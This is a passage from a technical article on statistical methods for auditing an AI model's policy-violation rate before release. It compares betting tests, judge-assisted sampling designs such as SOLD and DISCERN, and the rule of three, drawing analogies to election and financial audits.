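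This rule depends on the maximum that could be wrong with each output, whereas Neyman allocation depends on what the auditor expects to be wrong. If every output counts as at most one violation, that maximum is the same for all outputs and the rule is uniform sampling. The rule would differ from uniform sampling if the policy gave some violations more weight, or if reviewers read whole conversations with different numbers of replies.

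The assumed maximum must be a true upper limit. New Jersey's audit law allowed officials to assume that machines had miscounted at most 20% of the votes in any district. Hall and colleagues found no support for this limit and pointed to Humboldt County in California, where software had dropped a whole batch of 197 ballots without warning. An auditor who assumes that a judge misses at most a certain share of violations takes the same risk, because a bad judge could miss nearly all violations of one kind.

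### Combining groups in one test

Colorado's election audits have to combine different kinds of evidence. When Ottoboni and colleagues wrote, counties with about 98% of the state's voters could compare individual ballots with machine records, and the others could only use ballot polling. Their method, SUITE, tests the two groups separately and then combines the results.

If the outcome is wrong, the errors could all be in one group or be split between the two in any proportion. For each possible split, SUITE calculates how surprising the sample from each group would be and combines the two P-values, p₁ and p₂, with Fisher's formula, −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂). The audit can stop only if the combined evidence rules out every split that would make the outcome wrong.

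The same reasoning applies to flagged and passed outputs. The earlier sample, with 16 violations among 52 flagged outputs and none among 248 passed ones, seemed to justify a confident release under a normal approximation. A pool exactly at the limit has 200 violations, which could be split between the two groups in many ways. The split that is hardest to rule out has about 100 in each group and gives a combined P-value of about 0.6, far above 0.05.

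In a simulated Colorado contest with 110,000 ballots, a 1.8% margin and a 10% risk limit, comparing ballots everywhere would have taken 263 ballots if the auditors found no errors. Polling everywhere would have taken about 14,000. With SUITE, 1,200 ballots were enough in 94% of 10,000 simulations. The other 6% needed more, and Ottoboni and colleagues stress that such an audit can add ballots in stages only if the tests within each group allow the results to be checked repeatedly.

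### Financial audits guided by machine predictions

Election audits usually sample ballots without using predictions of which ones are wrong. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses machine predictions to guide the sampling. The auditor has a list of transactions, each with a reported value and a machine's prediction of the fraction misstated, and wants to know what share of the total value is misstated.

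The auditor bets against every possible share at once. At any time, the shares for which the bet's wealth is still below 1/δ form an interval, which contains the true share throughout the audit with probability at least 1 − δ. If the predictions are accurate, the best simple rule is to draw each transaction with probability proportional to its value times its predicted misstatement. In the simulations, sampling with predictions within 10% of the truth shrank the interval faster than sampling by value alone.

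This rule is dangerous when the predictions have no guaranteed accuracy. A large error in a transaction with a tiny chance of selection would again get a very large weight, so the auditor would have to keep every stake very small to avoid losing more than the available wealth. Shekhar and colleagues therefore also offer a safer method that samples by value and uses the predictions only to reduce noise. The method adjusts its use of the predictions according to how well they match what the auditor finds, so useless predictions end up with little or no influence.

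Shekhar and colleagues' main audit aims for an accurate estimate, so it stops only when the interval is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide. An auditor who needs only a verdict can stop as soon as the whole interval is on one side of the limit, however wide it is. Their appendix describes a version closer to this, but it stops early only to reject the claim that misstatement is small. A release audit should also be able to stop early when the model is good.

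### SCALE

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test to an auditor who can pay for either AI or human judgements. One of its examples is a provider certifying that its model's violation rate is below a threshold. The paper's method, SCALE, decides whether the rate is p₀ or a higher value p₁. The auditor acquires a fixed number of outputs and goes through them in order. The auditor sends each output either straight to a person or to an AI judge, and may escalate it to a person after seeing the AI's report. Every answer adds to a running log-likelihood ratio, and the audit stops when this total crosses an upper or lower boundary.

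A human label that follows an AI report adds only what the report left uncertain. Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that the output violates, given the report, if the overall rate is p₀ or p₁. When the evidence so far favours p₁, the value of the label is

q₁ log(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) log((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

q₀ and q₁ swap places when the evidence favours p₀. SCALE first escalates the reports for which this value is highest. While the evidence is close to even, it averages the rules for the two directions.

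In the experiments, the two rates were 10% and 20%, and the judge correctly classified 80% of violations and 80% of harmless outputs. With these values, the formulas give the following average amounts of evidence, measured as the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio.

| Information | If evidence favours 20% | If evidence favours 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI report alone | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Human label, no AI report | 0.044 | 0.037 |
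| Human label after an AI flag | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Human label after an AI pass | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Checking a flag gives five to seven times as much evidence as checking a pass. If a human label costs ten times as much as an AI report, checking a flag gives nearly as much evidence for the money as another AI report, while checking a pass gives at most about a sixth as much. The value of a check depends more on whether the AI flagged or passed the output than on the direction of the evidence.

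With those costs and a 1% limit on each error, SCALE cost 1,093 units on average under the less favourable of the two rates. That was 36% less than using only people, which cost 1,718, while using only AI cost 2,021. The saving rose to 39% when Ham and colleagues lowered the error limits to 0.01%. There was no saving when a human label cost only twice as much as an AI report, because using only people was just as cheap as SCALE, or when it cost 50 times as much, because using only AI was just as cheap.

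Most release auditors can't meet SCALE's assumptions, which are that human labels are always true and that the auditor knows how often the judge gives each report for violating and for harmless outputs. Ham and colleagues also give a version that estimates these frequencies from a pilot sample, but the pilot must contain enough outputs of both kinds. At a violation rate of 0.8%, finding 20 violations by random sampling takes about 2,500 human reviews.

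Like Wald's test, SCALE gives no guarantee when the true rate is between p₀ and p₁. It also treats the outputs as a sample from a larger population and needs at least as many as would settle the question if a person labelled every one. For rates of 0.8% and 1% and error limits of 5%, that is about 24,000 outputs, more than the whole pool in the running example.

### Bounding the error or minimising the loss

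All these tests cap how often the auditor reaches a wrong verdict when the rate is on the wrong side of the limit. They require outputs drawn at random with known probabilities and a chosen cap for each type of error, but no prior belief or explicit losses for wrong verdicts. Minimising the expected decision loss requires both, and to decide when to stop, the auditor must also express the burden of each review in the same units as the loss.

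A 5% limit on wrong releases caps the chance that an unacceptable model passes the audit, not the share of released models that are unacceptable. Suppose half of all candidate models have a failure rate of 0.8%, half are just above the 1% limit, and the auditor releases a model after 299 clean reviews. The acceptable models pass 9% of the time and the unacceptable ones 5%, so more than a third of the released models are over the 1% limit.

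Minimising expected loss takes such proportions into account through the prior belief, but it does not limit the chance of a wrong verdict at any particular failure rate. With the Beta(1, 99) belief and a budget of exactly 140 reviews, the auditor would release after a clean sample, which a model exactly at the limit produces 24% of the time. Ottoboni and colleagues note that audits based on prior beliefs are generally not risk-limiting for this reason. But the auditor can look at the labels as often as they like, because the updated belief depends on the labels and not on the reason for stopping.

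A bounded error is therefore easier to defend to people who do not trust the developer's prior, such as regulators. Expected loss is the better guide for an organisation that can state its losses and has relevant experience with earlier models. The auditor can also combine the two approaches by choosing stakes and outputs that should work well under the prior, while the betting test protects against a wrong release if the prior is mistaken.

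### When the budget ends without a verdict

An election audit always ends in an answer because the auditors can count every ballot. If the evidence crosses neither boundary, SCALE runs a final test with a fixed number of labels, for which it reserves part of its permitted error. An auditor who can review only 300 of 20,000 outputs usually cannot use either method.

In the running example, a betting test with random reviews and a 5% limit can release the model within 300 reviews only if the first 299 are clean, which happens about 9% of the time. Most of the other audits will end with no verdict, since a rate of 0.8% seldom produces enough violations to justify a block.

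The auditor should decide in advance what happens if the test ends without a verdict. Blocking by default preserves the limit on wrong releases but gives up the limit on wrong blocks. Releasing by default does the reverse and would make the test nearly useless as a safeguard. The auditor could instead report an inconclusive result, which some of the sequential tests that Ham and colleagues review already allow, but someone must still decide whether to release the model.

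Comparing expected losses always gives a verdict. In the run with one violation in 300 reviews, the betting test ends with a wealth of 2.22 and no verdict. For the same labels, under the Beta(1, 99) belief and the running example's costs, blocking has a very slightly lower expected loss than releasing.

If the organisation can pay for more reviews, the auditor can continue the betting test from 2.22 without weakening its guarantee. A further 274 clean reviews would allow release. A model with a violation rate of 0.2% would produce such a run 58% of the time, and one at 0.8% would do so 11% of the time.

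## Choosing outputs so that the evidence accumulates fastest

With random reviews, each clean output adds at most about 1% to the wealth of a betting test for release, so passing takes 299 reviews even if every reviewed output is clean. To reach a verdict sooner, the auditor can also choose which outputs to review. The test's guarantee still holds as long as the auditor fixes each output's labelling probability before seeing its label and weights the label accordingly. The best choice is the one that makes the wealth grow fastest, which can differ a good deal from the one that gives the most accurate estimate.

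*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) works out this choice for a related decision. A developer who has updated a language model wants to know whether its accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. The paper's method, SOLD (Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs), picks one prompt at a time for human labelling and stops when the answer is clear.

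### How SOLD works

For each prompt, let y be 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average of y over the pool, d, is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the update is an improvement if d is above 0.05, a deterioration if d is below −0.05, and a negligible change otherwise.

SOLD runs four bets on the same labels. If the bet that d is above 0.05 succeeds, the developer declares an improvement. If the bet that d is below −0.05 succeeds, the developer declares a deterioration. The other two bets are that d is below 0.05 and that d is above −0.05, and both must succeed before the developer can call the change negligible. Whatever the true change, a wrong decision requires one of two false bets to succeed. Each bet must therefore reach a wealth of 40, not 20, to keep the total chance of a wrong decision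 at 5%.

Take the bet on an improvement. Before any labelling, the judge gives each prompt a probability for each of the three outcomes. Its prediction m is the probability of 1 minus the probability of −1, and m̄ is the average prediction over the pool. Let r be how often the selection rule draws a prompt compared with uniform sampling, so that r = 2 means twice as often. Once a person has labelled the prompt, the judge-corrected estimate of d from that single label is

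Z = m̄ + (y − m)/r,

and the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − 0.05), where λ is the stake.

The growth rate g is the average logarithm of this multiplier. The wealth reaches 40 after about log(40)/g draws, so doubling g halves the number of draws. In 1956, John Kelly proposed maximising g for repeated bets. SOLD searches for the labelling probabilities and stake that together maximise g. It uses the human label for every prompt that has one and the judge's probabilities for the rest, and recalculates after each new label.

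The wealth must never fall below zero, or the guarantee fails. Because the stake comes before the draw, it has to be safe for every prompt in the pool and every label a person might give. Zhou and colleagues call the largest amount by which an outcome could fall below the judge's prediction the prompt's downside, h. Here h is m + 1, since the worst outcome is −1. Such a surprise lowers Z by h/r. If H is the largest value of h/r in the pool, the stake is safe when

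λ(0.05 − m̄ + H) ≤ 1.

A single prompt with a large downside and a tiny chance of selection therefore keeps the stake small on every draw, including draws of other prompts. The same condition sets a floor on labelling: every prompt needs

r ≥ t × h, where t = λ/(1 + λ(m̄ − 0.05)).

A larger stake requires a higher floor. Above the floor, the best design spreads the remaining draws so that a small increase in labelling probability would add the same growth everywhere. Neyman allocation applies the same principle to variance instead of growth.

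Zhou and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two prompts. For a near-certain prompt, the judge assigns a 99% chance that only the new version is right and 0.5% to each of the other two outcomes. For a toss-up prompt, it assigns a 40% chance that only the new version is right and a 40% chance that only the old one is. The standard deviation of the outcome is 0.157 for the near-certain prompt and 0.894 for the toss-up, so Neyman allocation selects the near-certain prompt for labeling about a sixth as often. But the near-certain prompt's downside is 1.985, compared with 1 for the toss-up. The ratio of downside to standard deviation is 12.6 for the near-certain prompt and 1.1 for the toss-up, so the near-certain prompt restricts the stake about eleven times as much, even though the judge assigns the damaging label only a 0.5% chance.

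In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds, Neyman allocation would draw near-certain prompts at 0.3 times the uniform rate. A label of −1 on one of them would give an estimate Z of about −6.1, although the true change can't be below −1. The largest safe stake would therefore be 0.16, compared with 0.65 under uniform sampling. This smaller stake would make the wealth grow slowly even if no such label ever appeared.

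SOLD includes some protection against a bad judge. It mixes its preferred design with uniform sampling, which gets a weight of 25% on the first draw and 2.5% by the hundredth. It also spreads the wealth over all stakes from zero up to the calculated one, in case that one is too large. It draws with replacement and reuses the label when a prompt comes up again, so it may need fewer labels than draws. When the change looks negligible, two bets in opposite directions must both succeed, and SOLD may choose at random between two designs. In one small example, choosing at random took about 17% fewer draws than any single design.

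Zhou and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, no test that bets on judge-corrected estimates needs fewer draws on average than theirs as the permitted error shrinks towards zero. The result concerns the number of draws, but the developer pays for labels. It also does not cover ordinary error levels such as 5%, where the evidence comes from experiments.

### How many labels it saves

The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts, a tolerance of 5 points and judges that were right between 84.1% and 99.9% of the time. The true change was 0, 7, 9 or 11 points. In half the settings, the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the prompts. In the other half, their answers always differed, as free-text answers usually do. Zhou and colleagues ran every method on 100 pools for each combination of settings.

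They then replayed real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, for four updates of open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, and the answer key stood in for human labels. The table shows the average number of labels relative to SOLD when the judge's probabilities are not adjusted. The "fixed-size test" row is for a design that Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer published in 2012 to maximise the power of a single test comparing two models.

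| Selection rule | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform, corrected with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Fixed-size test | 1.35 | 3.14 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform, judge ignored | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of the gap between SOLD and Neyman allocation arises in betting tests. Zhou and colleagues gave every selection rule in the table SOLD's bets, so the cap on the stake had its full effect on Neyman allocation. An auditor who spends a fixed budget and then compares an estimate with the limit has no stake to cap, and Neyman allocation still gives the smallest variance. The figure of 6.49 doesn't measure how Neyman allocation performs in that kind of audit.

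The cap still reflects a real danger that the judge could be wrong about outputs people almost never check. A betting test has to allow for this possibility, which a normal approximation largely ignores.

SOLD needs modestly fewer labels than judge-corrected uniform sampling, which is the more useful comparison for an auditor. In the simulations, adding the judge's correction to uniform sampling roughly halved the number of labels, and choosing prompts as well saved about another 14%. On MMLU-Pro, the correction saved about three quarters of the labels, and choosing prompts saved about a quarter of the remainder. The benefit of choosing prompts also depends on the judge. Judge-corrected uniform sampling needed 1.04 times as many labels as SOLD with the weakest judge and 1.29 times as many with the best.

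Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge was more accurate. In the hardest simulated case, where the answers always differed and the true change was 7 points, it needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was right 93.3% of the time and 2,743 with one that was right 99.9% of the time. SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate judge. Neyman allocation hardly ever draws prompts the judge is nearly certain about, and a more accurate judge is nearly certain about more of them. When the change is close to the tolerance relative to the noise in the labels, the best stake is small anyway, the floor has no effect, and SOLD's design approaches Neyman allocation.

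A third test used EVOUNA, a collection of questions with answers from five question-answering systems, in which human annotators marked each answer. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases, and uniform sampling without the judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD on average.

### When the judge's probabilities are wrong

If the judge's probabilities are wrong, the audit needs more labels, but the chance of a wrong decision stays within its limit because the estimate Z is still unbiased and the stake already allows for every possible label. Refitting corrects the probabilities by adjusting them to the labels collected so far.

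Zhou and colleagues corrupted the simulated judge in eight ways and ran 320 combinations. SOLD with refitting needed the fewest labels in 189 of them and was within 5% of the fewest in 254. Refitting mattered most when the judge was severely overconfident, or when it was biased towards the old version and the answers always differed. Without refitting, SOLD needed 1.95 times as many labels in the first case and 2.36 times as many in the second. Refitting helped little when the judge was confidently wrong about a few scattered prompts. When this affected 5% of prompts, the 2012 design beat SOLD by 12% in the free-text setting.

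Refitting had a smaller effect on real data. It cut the number of labels SOLD used by 14% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude Opus 5.5 gave overly cautious probabilities, but raised it by 6% on EVOUNA.

### What the floor means for a release audit

The same formulas apply to a single model's violation rate. Here y is 1 for a violation, f is the judge's probability of a violation, and the auditor bets that the rate is below the limit. An unexpected violation now hurts the bet, so an output's downside is 1 − f. In the running example, that is 0.7 for a flagged output and 0.998 for a passed one. Nearly the whole pool has a downside close to 1, so any large stake requires nearly uniform sampling.

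Suppose the judge is right to assign probabilities of 30% to flagged outputs and 0.2% to passed ones. Neyman allocation sends 17% of the reviews to flagged outputs, and the design that accumulates evidence fastest sends about 12%. The two designs need almost the same number of draws because passed outputs are so numerous that even Neyman allocation gives them plenty of reviews.

Suppose a more accurate judge can identify 15,000 of the passed outputs as almost certainly clean, with a violation probability of one in 100,000. The other 4,600 have a probability of 0.85%, so the total number of violations barely changes. Neyman allocation would give the 15,000 near-certain outputs only 22 of 300 reviews. The standard error of the estimated rate would fall from 0.31 to 0.19 percentage points, but the stake would have to stay below about 0.1, and the betting test would take much longer.

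| Selection rule | Draws to release, original judge | Draws to release, sharper judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, corrected with the judge | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Neyman allocation | 6,000 | 15,900 |
| Fastest growth | 5,900 | 3,600 |

The design that accumulates evidence fastest gives the 15,000 near-certain outputs about 46% of the draws, compared with 7% under Neyman allocation. The auditor would need somewhat fewer reviews than draws because some outputs are drawn more than once.

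None of these figures is anywhere near 300. A bound that Zhou and colleagues prove on the growth rate implies that g in a release test is at most

(limit − true rate)/(1 − limit).

With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.8%, this gives a minimum of about 1,500 draws, no matter how good the judge is or how the outputs are selected. Even with a true rate of 0.1%, the minimum is about 330. An auditor who has 300 reviews and wants a 5% limit on wrong releases therefore can't expect to reach a release through better selection alone.

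To justify a block, the auditor bets in the other direction, that the rate is above the limit. This bet suffers when the judge expected a violation and the output turns out to be clean. If the judge gives a passed output zero probability of being a violation, reviewing it cannot hurt the bet, so the auditor never has to draw it. A simple count also shows why passed outputs aren't needed, since 201 confirmed violations among the flagged outputs would put the running example's pool over its limit whatever the passed outputs contain. The evidence for a block, unlike the evidence for a release, can therefore come entirely from flagged outputs.

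### Paying only for disagreement

Where both versions give the same answer, the right answer cannot affect the comparison. This fact saved labels in Bui and Mai's audits, and *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses it to bound the difference in the versions' error rates. That difference can't exceed the share of inputs on which the versions disagree, which a computer can measure without human labels.

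His method, DISCERN, uses this in two stages. First, it runs both versions on unlabelled inputs and keeps an anytime-valid upper bound on the disagreement rate. If the bound falls below the tolerance, the method certifies the update as safe without any human labels. Otherwise, people label a random share of the disagreements until the method can either certify the update or raise an alarm.

Let ρ be the fraction of inputs on which the versions disagree and ε the tolerance. A difference of ε over all inputs is an average difference of ε/ρ over the disagreements, which is larger and easier to detect. An auditor who knows where the versions disagree needs a number of labels that grows as ρ²/ε², and Balachandran proves that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For an auditor who samples without that knowledge, the number grows as ρ/ε². If the versions disagree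 on 5% of inputs, knowing where they disagree cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 20.

The tests replayed more than 14,000 audits of 785 updates. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the harmless updates that were eligible for a certificate got one without any labels. Many of these updates were tiny, such as compressing a classifier's weights or retraining it from a different random start, and the old and new versions hardly ever disagreed. A separate comparison covered 29 harmless updates in the "audited band", where disagreement rates were between 1% and 20% and labels were needed.

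| Method | Median labels to a verdict |
|---|---|
| DISCERN | 70 |
| Active testing on all inputs | 1,948.5 |
| Uniform sampling | 2,098 |
| Uniform sampling with prediction-powered correction | 2,845 |

The active-testing rule used the same judge as DISCERN but could also request labels for inputs where the versions agreed. Balachandran built these competing methods himself because he found no published sequential method for comparing two versions. The prediction-powered method did worse than uniform sampling, even with perfect predictions. It labelled only half of the inputs it drew, so its weights widened the range of possible estimates. This slowed the test by more than the skipped labels saved. Small labelling probabilities hurt Neyman allocation in a similar way.

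### Free text breaks the premise

All of DISCERN's test updates were classifiers, including the language models, which Balachandran had fine-tuned to sort film reviews and news stories. In a release audit, the outputs are usually free text, and two versions rarely write the same reply. Even in EVOUNA, where many answers are short facts, two systems gave identical answers to at most 10% of the questions. If two versions disagree on 90% of prompts, the bound that needs no human review guarantees only that their violation rates differ by at most 90 percentage points.

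If an auditor instead treats two replies as agreeing whenever the judge passes both, the certificate will describe the judge's grades rather than the violation rate, because only one of the two replies may break the policy. In the running example, the judge misses about 39 violations, and a new version with twice as many missed violations would look just as good. Balachandran excludes this case, saying that "open-ended judged generation remains outside the theory". He extends the method to losses that change smoothly with a model's numerical score, but a written reply is not such a score.

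A comparison also doesn't show whether the new version meets the absolute limit, so the auditor would need to know the predecessor's rate. If an earlier audit had shown that this rate was below 0.6%, certifying that the update adds less than 0.3 percentage points would put the new version below 0.9%, provided that both findings concern the same kind of prompts and the auditor adds together their chances of error.

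DISCERN would suit an update to the judge better than an update to the model. A judge either flags or passes each output, so when the auditor replaces an old judge with a new one, only the outputs that the two judges grade differently can change the comparison of their error rates.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

In Balachandran's comparison, DISCERN needed about a twenty-eighth as many labels as its closest rival. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it needed 2.88 times as many labels as SOLD in the simulations, 2.59 times as many on EVOUNA and 6.65 times as many on MMLU-Pro. Both results can be right because the rivals had different information.

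The methods Balachandran compared with DISCERN used labels on inputs where the versions agreed, so his comparison mainly measures the value of skipping those inputs. Zhou and colleagues let every method count identical answers as zero without a label, which removed DISCERN's main advantage. Their comparison therefore depended on how each method labeled the disagreements. Unlike SOLD, DISCERN could not use the judge to correct its estimate.

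Zhou and colleagues also had DISCERN label every disagreement it drew. In Balachandran's own tests, labelling every disagreement took a median of 671 labels on comparable updates, while labelling a random share of them took 327. Zhou and colleagues' comparison therefore probably understates what a well-tuned DISCERN could do, although halving the number of labels would not close the gap on MMLU-Pro.

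Based on these results, where outputs can coincide, the auditor should first remove the ones that cannot affect the verdict. This is often the larger saving, though a free-text safety audit has few such outputs to remove. The judge's correction comes next, and then a growth-based choice among the remaining outputs, which adds a smaller gain.

### Methods that aim for a narrow interval

Several recent methods also choose outputs one at a time and keep their guarantee whenever the review stops, but they stop when an interval around the rate is narrow enough. An auditor could stop once the interval no longer contains the limit, as in a financial audit, but the methods would still choose outputs to narrow the interval rather than to reach a decision as quickly as possible.

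*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes the method closest to SOLD. The method also selects by growth rate, using earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. To shrink the interval from both sides, it places a bet against each end and chooses the labelling probabilities that maximise the growth rate of the slower bet. SOLD instead concentrates on the decision threshold.

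In Hsu and Shekhar's tests on pools of 500 questions, the growth-based rule did much worse than uniform sampling when combined with betting, even though it was given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. They attribute this to small labelling probabilities, which again forced the bets to stay small. An alternative to betting, which compares the likelihood of each answer under the predictions with its likelihood under the closest rival explanation, suffered less from small labelling probabilities but more from bad predictions. No rule was best in every test, and uniform sampling was often competitive. It isn't clear why SOLD's growth-based design did so much better against uniform sampling, but the two teams studied different targets and pools.

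*CELEUS* (2026) tries to reduce variance by filling in unevaluated items with a smaller model's predictions and giving more weight to items where those predictions are likely to be wrong. On three benchmarks, it reached an interval 5 percentage points wide with 54% to 62% fewer evaluations than betting with uniform sampling.

The *CELEUS* appendix includes a safety test of Qwen2.5-72B on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. *CELEUS* needed a median of 529 evaluations, compared with 745.5 for uniform sampling. A toxicity classifier supplied the reference scores, so no human reviewed anything, and the researchers picked a sampling setting after trying five on the same prompts. The stopping rule is also poorly suited to a release-or-block decision. It ends the test when the interval is 5 points wide, but the average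 toxicity score was only 4.7%. If the limit on average toxicity were 1%, the audit could have stopped earlier, and if it were 4%, the audit might have stopped too soon to decide.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses actual human labels. Its method, AAELI, learns from past reviews how unpredictable the human label is for each kind of item, then sets the probability of review in proportion to that unpredictability, subject to a minimum. This is Neyman allocation with a floor, although the floor is the same for every item and does not rise with the downside. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies, AAELI needed about 870 labels to estimate how often a judge agreed with people, with an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best rival needed about 1,100. For the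 share of news headlines that contained misinformation, AAELI needed 616 labels and the best rival 742.

In one of their simulations, choosing items for human review by the judges' uncertainty did no better than uniform sampling, and choosing them by disagreement among judges did markedly worse. Choosing by the learned spread of the human labels saved about 10% compared with uniform sampling. A judge's uncertainty is therefore a weak substitute for knowing where people's labels are hard to predict.

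### Tests on safety audits

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of verdict-driven selection in a safety audit of a frontier model, though a longer search might find one. The evidence for SOLD concerns accuracy on questions with known answers, and that for DISCERN concerns classifiers. In most of these tests, the outcomes that determined the result were much more common than violations would be in a pool with a 1% limit.

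*Noisy but Valid* (2026) is the closest match to the release-or-block decision. It tests whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is above a threshold when the judges are imperfect, using safety annotations for replies from Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, and thresholds from 1% to 99%. It addresses how to reach a valid verdict despite the judges' mistakes, a problem an auditor has to solve before the choice of outputs can help.

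*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) is an example of current practice. It runs the same prompts many times and estimates each model's failure rate from a judge's labels. To check the judge, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen outputs. They also recommend an extra check that oversamples replies to harmful requests near the line between a safe answer and a failure to refuse, because the estimated failure rate depends most on where the judge draws that line. This extra check selects outputs by how much they influence the estimate, without considering a limit on the failure rate or the consequences of a wrong verdict. A random sample of 100 is also small for checking the judge. If the judge wrongly passed violations in 1% of all outputs, the sample would have about a 37% chance of containing none of them.

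## Rare violations among outputs that the judge passes

The evidence for a block and the evidence for a release come from different parts of the pool. In the running example, the pool is over its limit if more than half of the 400 flagged outputs violate, whatever the rest contain. If 80% of the flagged outputs violated, an auditor who drew from them at random would need fewer than 20 reviews on average to show, with a betting test, that more than half do.

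Reviewing only the flagged outputs cannot justify a release. Even if reviewers read all 400 and found no violations, the unflagged outputs could still contain thousands. In the example, about 120 flagged outputs violate, which uses 0.6 percentage points of the 1% limit. The pool is therefore within the limit only if at most about 80 unflagged outputs violate, or about 0.4% of them, and only reviews of unflagged outputs can show that.

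### What a clean sample proves

Suppose n random reviews of unflagged outputs find no violations. If a share r of those outputs violates, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − r)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the auditor finds the r at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After surgeons began reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a risk of 3/n is still possible after zero events in n patients.

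To show that the violation rate among unflagged outputs is below 80 in 19,600, the auditor needs to review about 735 of them and find no violations. This assumes the auditor already knows that the flagged group contains 120 violations, and learning that could take another 400 reviews. At the true rate of 0.2%, only about 23% of samples of 735 would contain no violations. The auditor can plan to allow one or two violations, but then needs a larger sample.

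| Violations allowed in the unflagged sample | Reviews needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 735 | 23% |
| 1 | about 1,160 | 33% |
| 2 | about 1,540 | 40% |

The auditor has to choose a row in advance, because trying each in turn would raise the chance of error. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies, shows that the number of runs needed grows in the same way under a looser standard. Certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

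The rule of three requires each output to be drawn separately at random from the whole pool, and it holds even when many outputs resemble each other. Drawing 30 prompts and reviewing ten replies to each violates this requirement, because replies to the same prompt tend to fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 reviews provide about as much information as 158 independent ones.

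Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents have a similar problem, because some of the documents nobody reads may be relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common check in which lawyers sample the unread documents and stop searching only if the sample contains nothing relevant. Teams that fail often search further and sample again, which makes them more likely to pass by chance.

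### Why the highest scores are not enough

Reviewing only the 300 highest-scored outputs finds many violations, but it would find the same number whether 0.2% or 2% of the unflagged outputs were violations. Kaur argues that a result is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models doesn't help distinguish them. Likewise, reviews of flagged outputs are no evidence about the unflagged ones unless the auditor assumes some link between the violation rates of the two groups.

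A release therefore requires that every output have some chance of review. If the selection rule could never pick a particular 201 outputs, those alone might put the pool over its limit, and reviewing the others would not reveal it. The auditor must also know each output's probability of being labelled. If staff read whichever outputs interest them, the auditor cannot work out how many unread outputs each reviewed one represents.

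The probabilities can still differ greatly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that measures the share of a platform's views that go to content that breaks a policy. Each day, the system draws a random sample that favours widely viewed content and content that a classifier scores as risky, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the sample, so the system can collect far more labels than a release auditor with human reviewers.

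### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing more often from places where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. Let qᵢ be the probability that a draw selects output i, compared with 1/N under uniform sampling. A violation found there gets the weight

wᵢ = (1/N)/qᵢ,

and the estimated rate is the average of wᵢyᵢ over the draws. This is inverse-probability weighting for repeated draws.

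If the auditor could draw only violations, each with equal probability, every weight would equal the violation rate θ, and a single review would give the exact rate. In practice the auditor has to rely on predictions of which outputs are violations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which applied the method to trained agents, shows that when the predicted failure probabilities f are correct, the best rule draws in proportion to √f. To guard against bad predictions, the paper replaces the square root with an adjustable power of f, and lower powers bring the draws closer to uniform.

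The savings can be large when failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values lead to failures, samples them more often and reweights the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. But Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures for a reliable estimate. Their problems also had known answers, so checking an answer took almost no effort.

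### When the judge is confidently wrong

Importance sampling works badly when violations are common among outputs that the judge scores as having almost no risk. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that sampling based on a classifier's scores assumes the scores are calibrated, which they often are not for rare categories.

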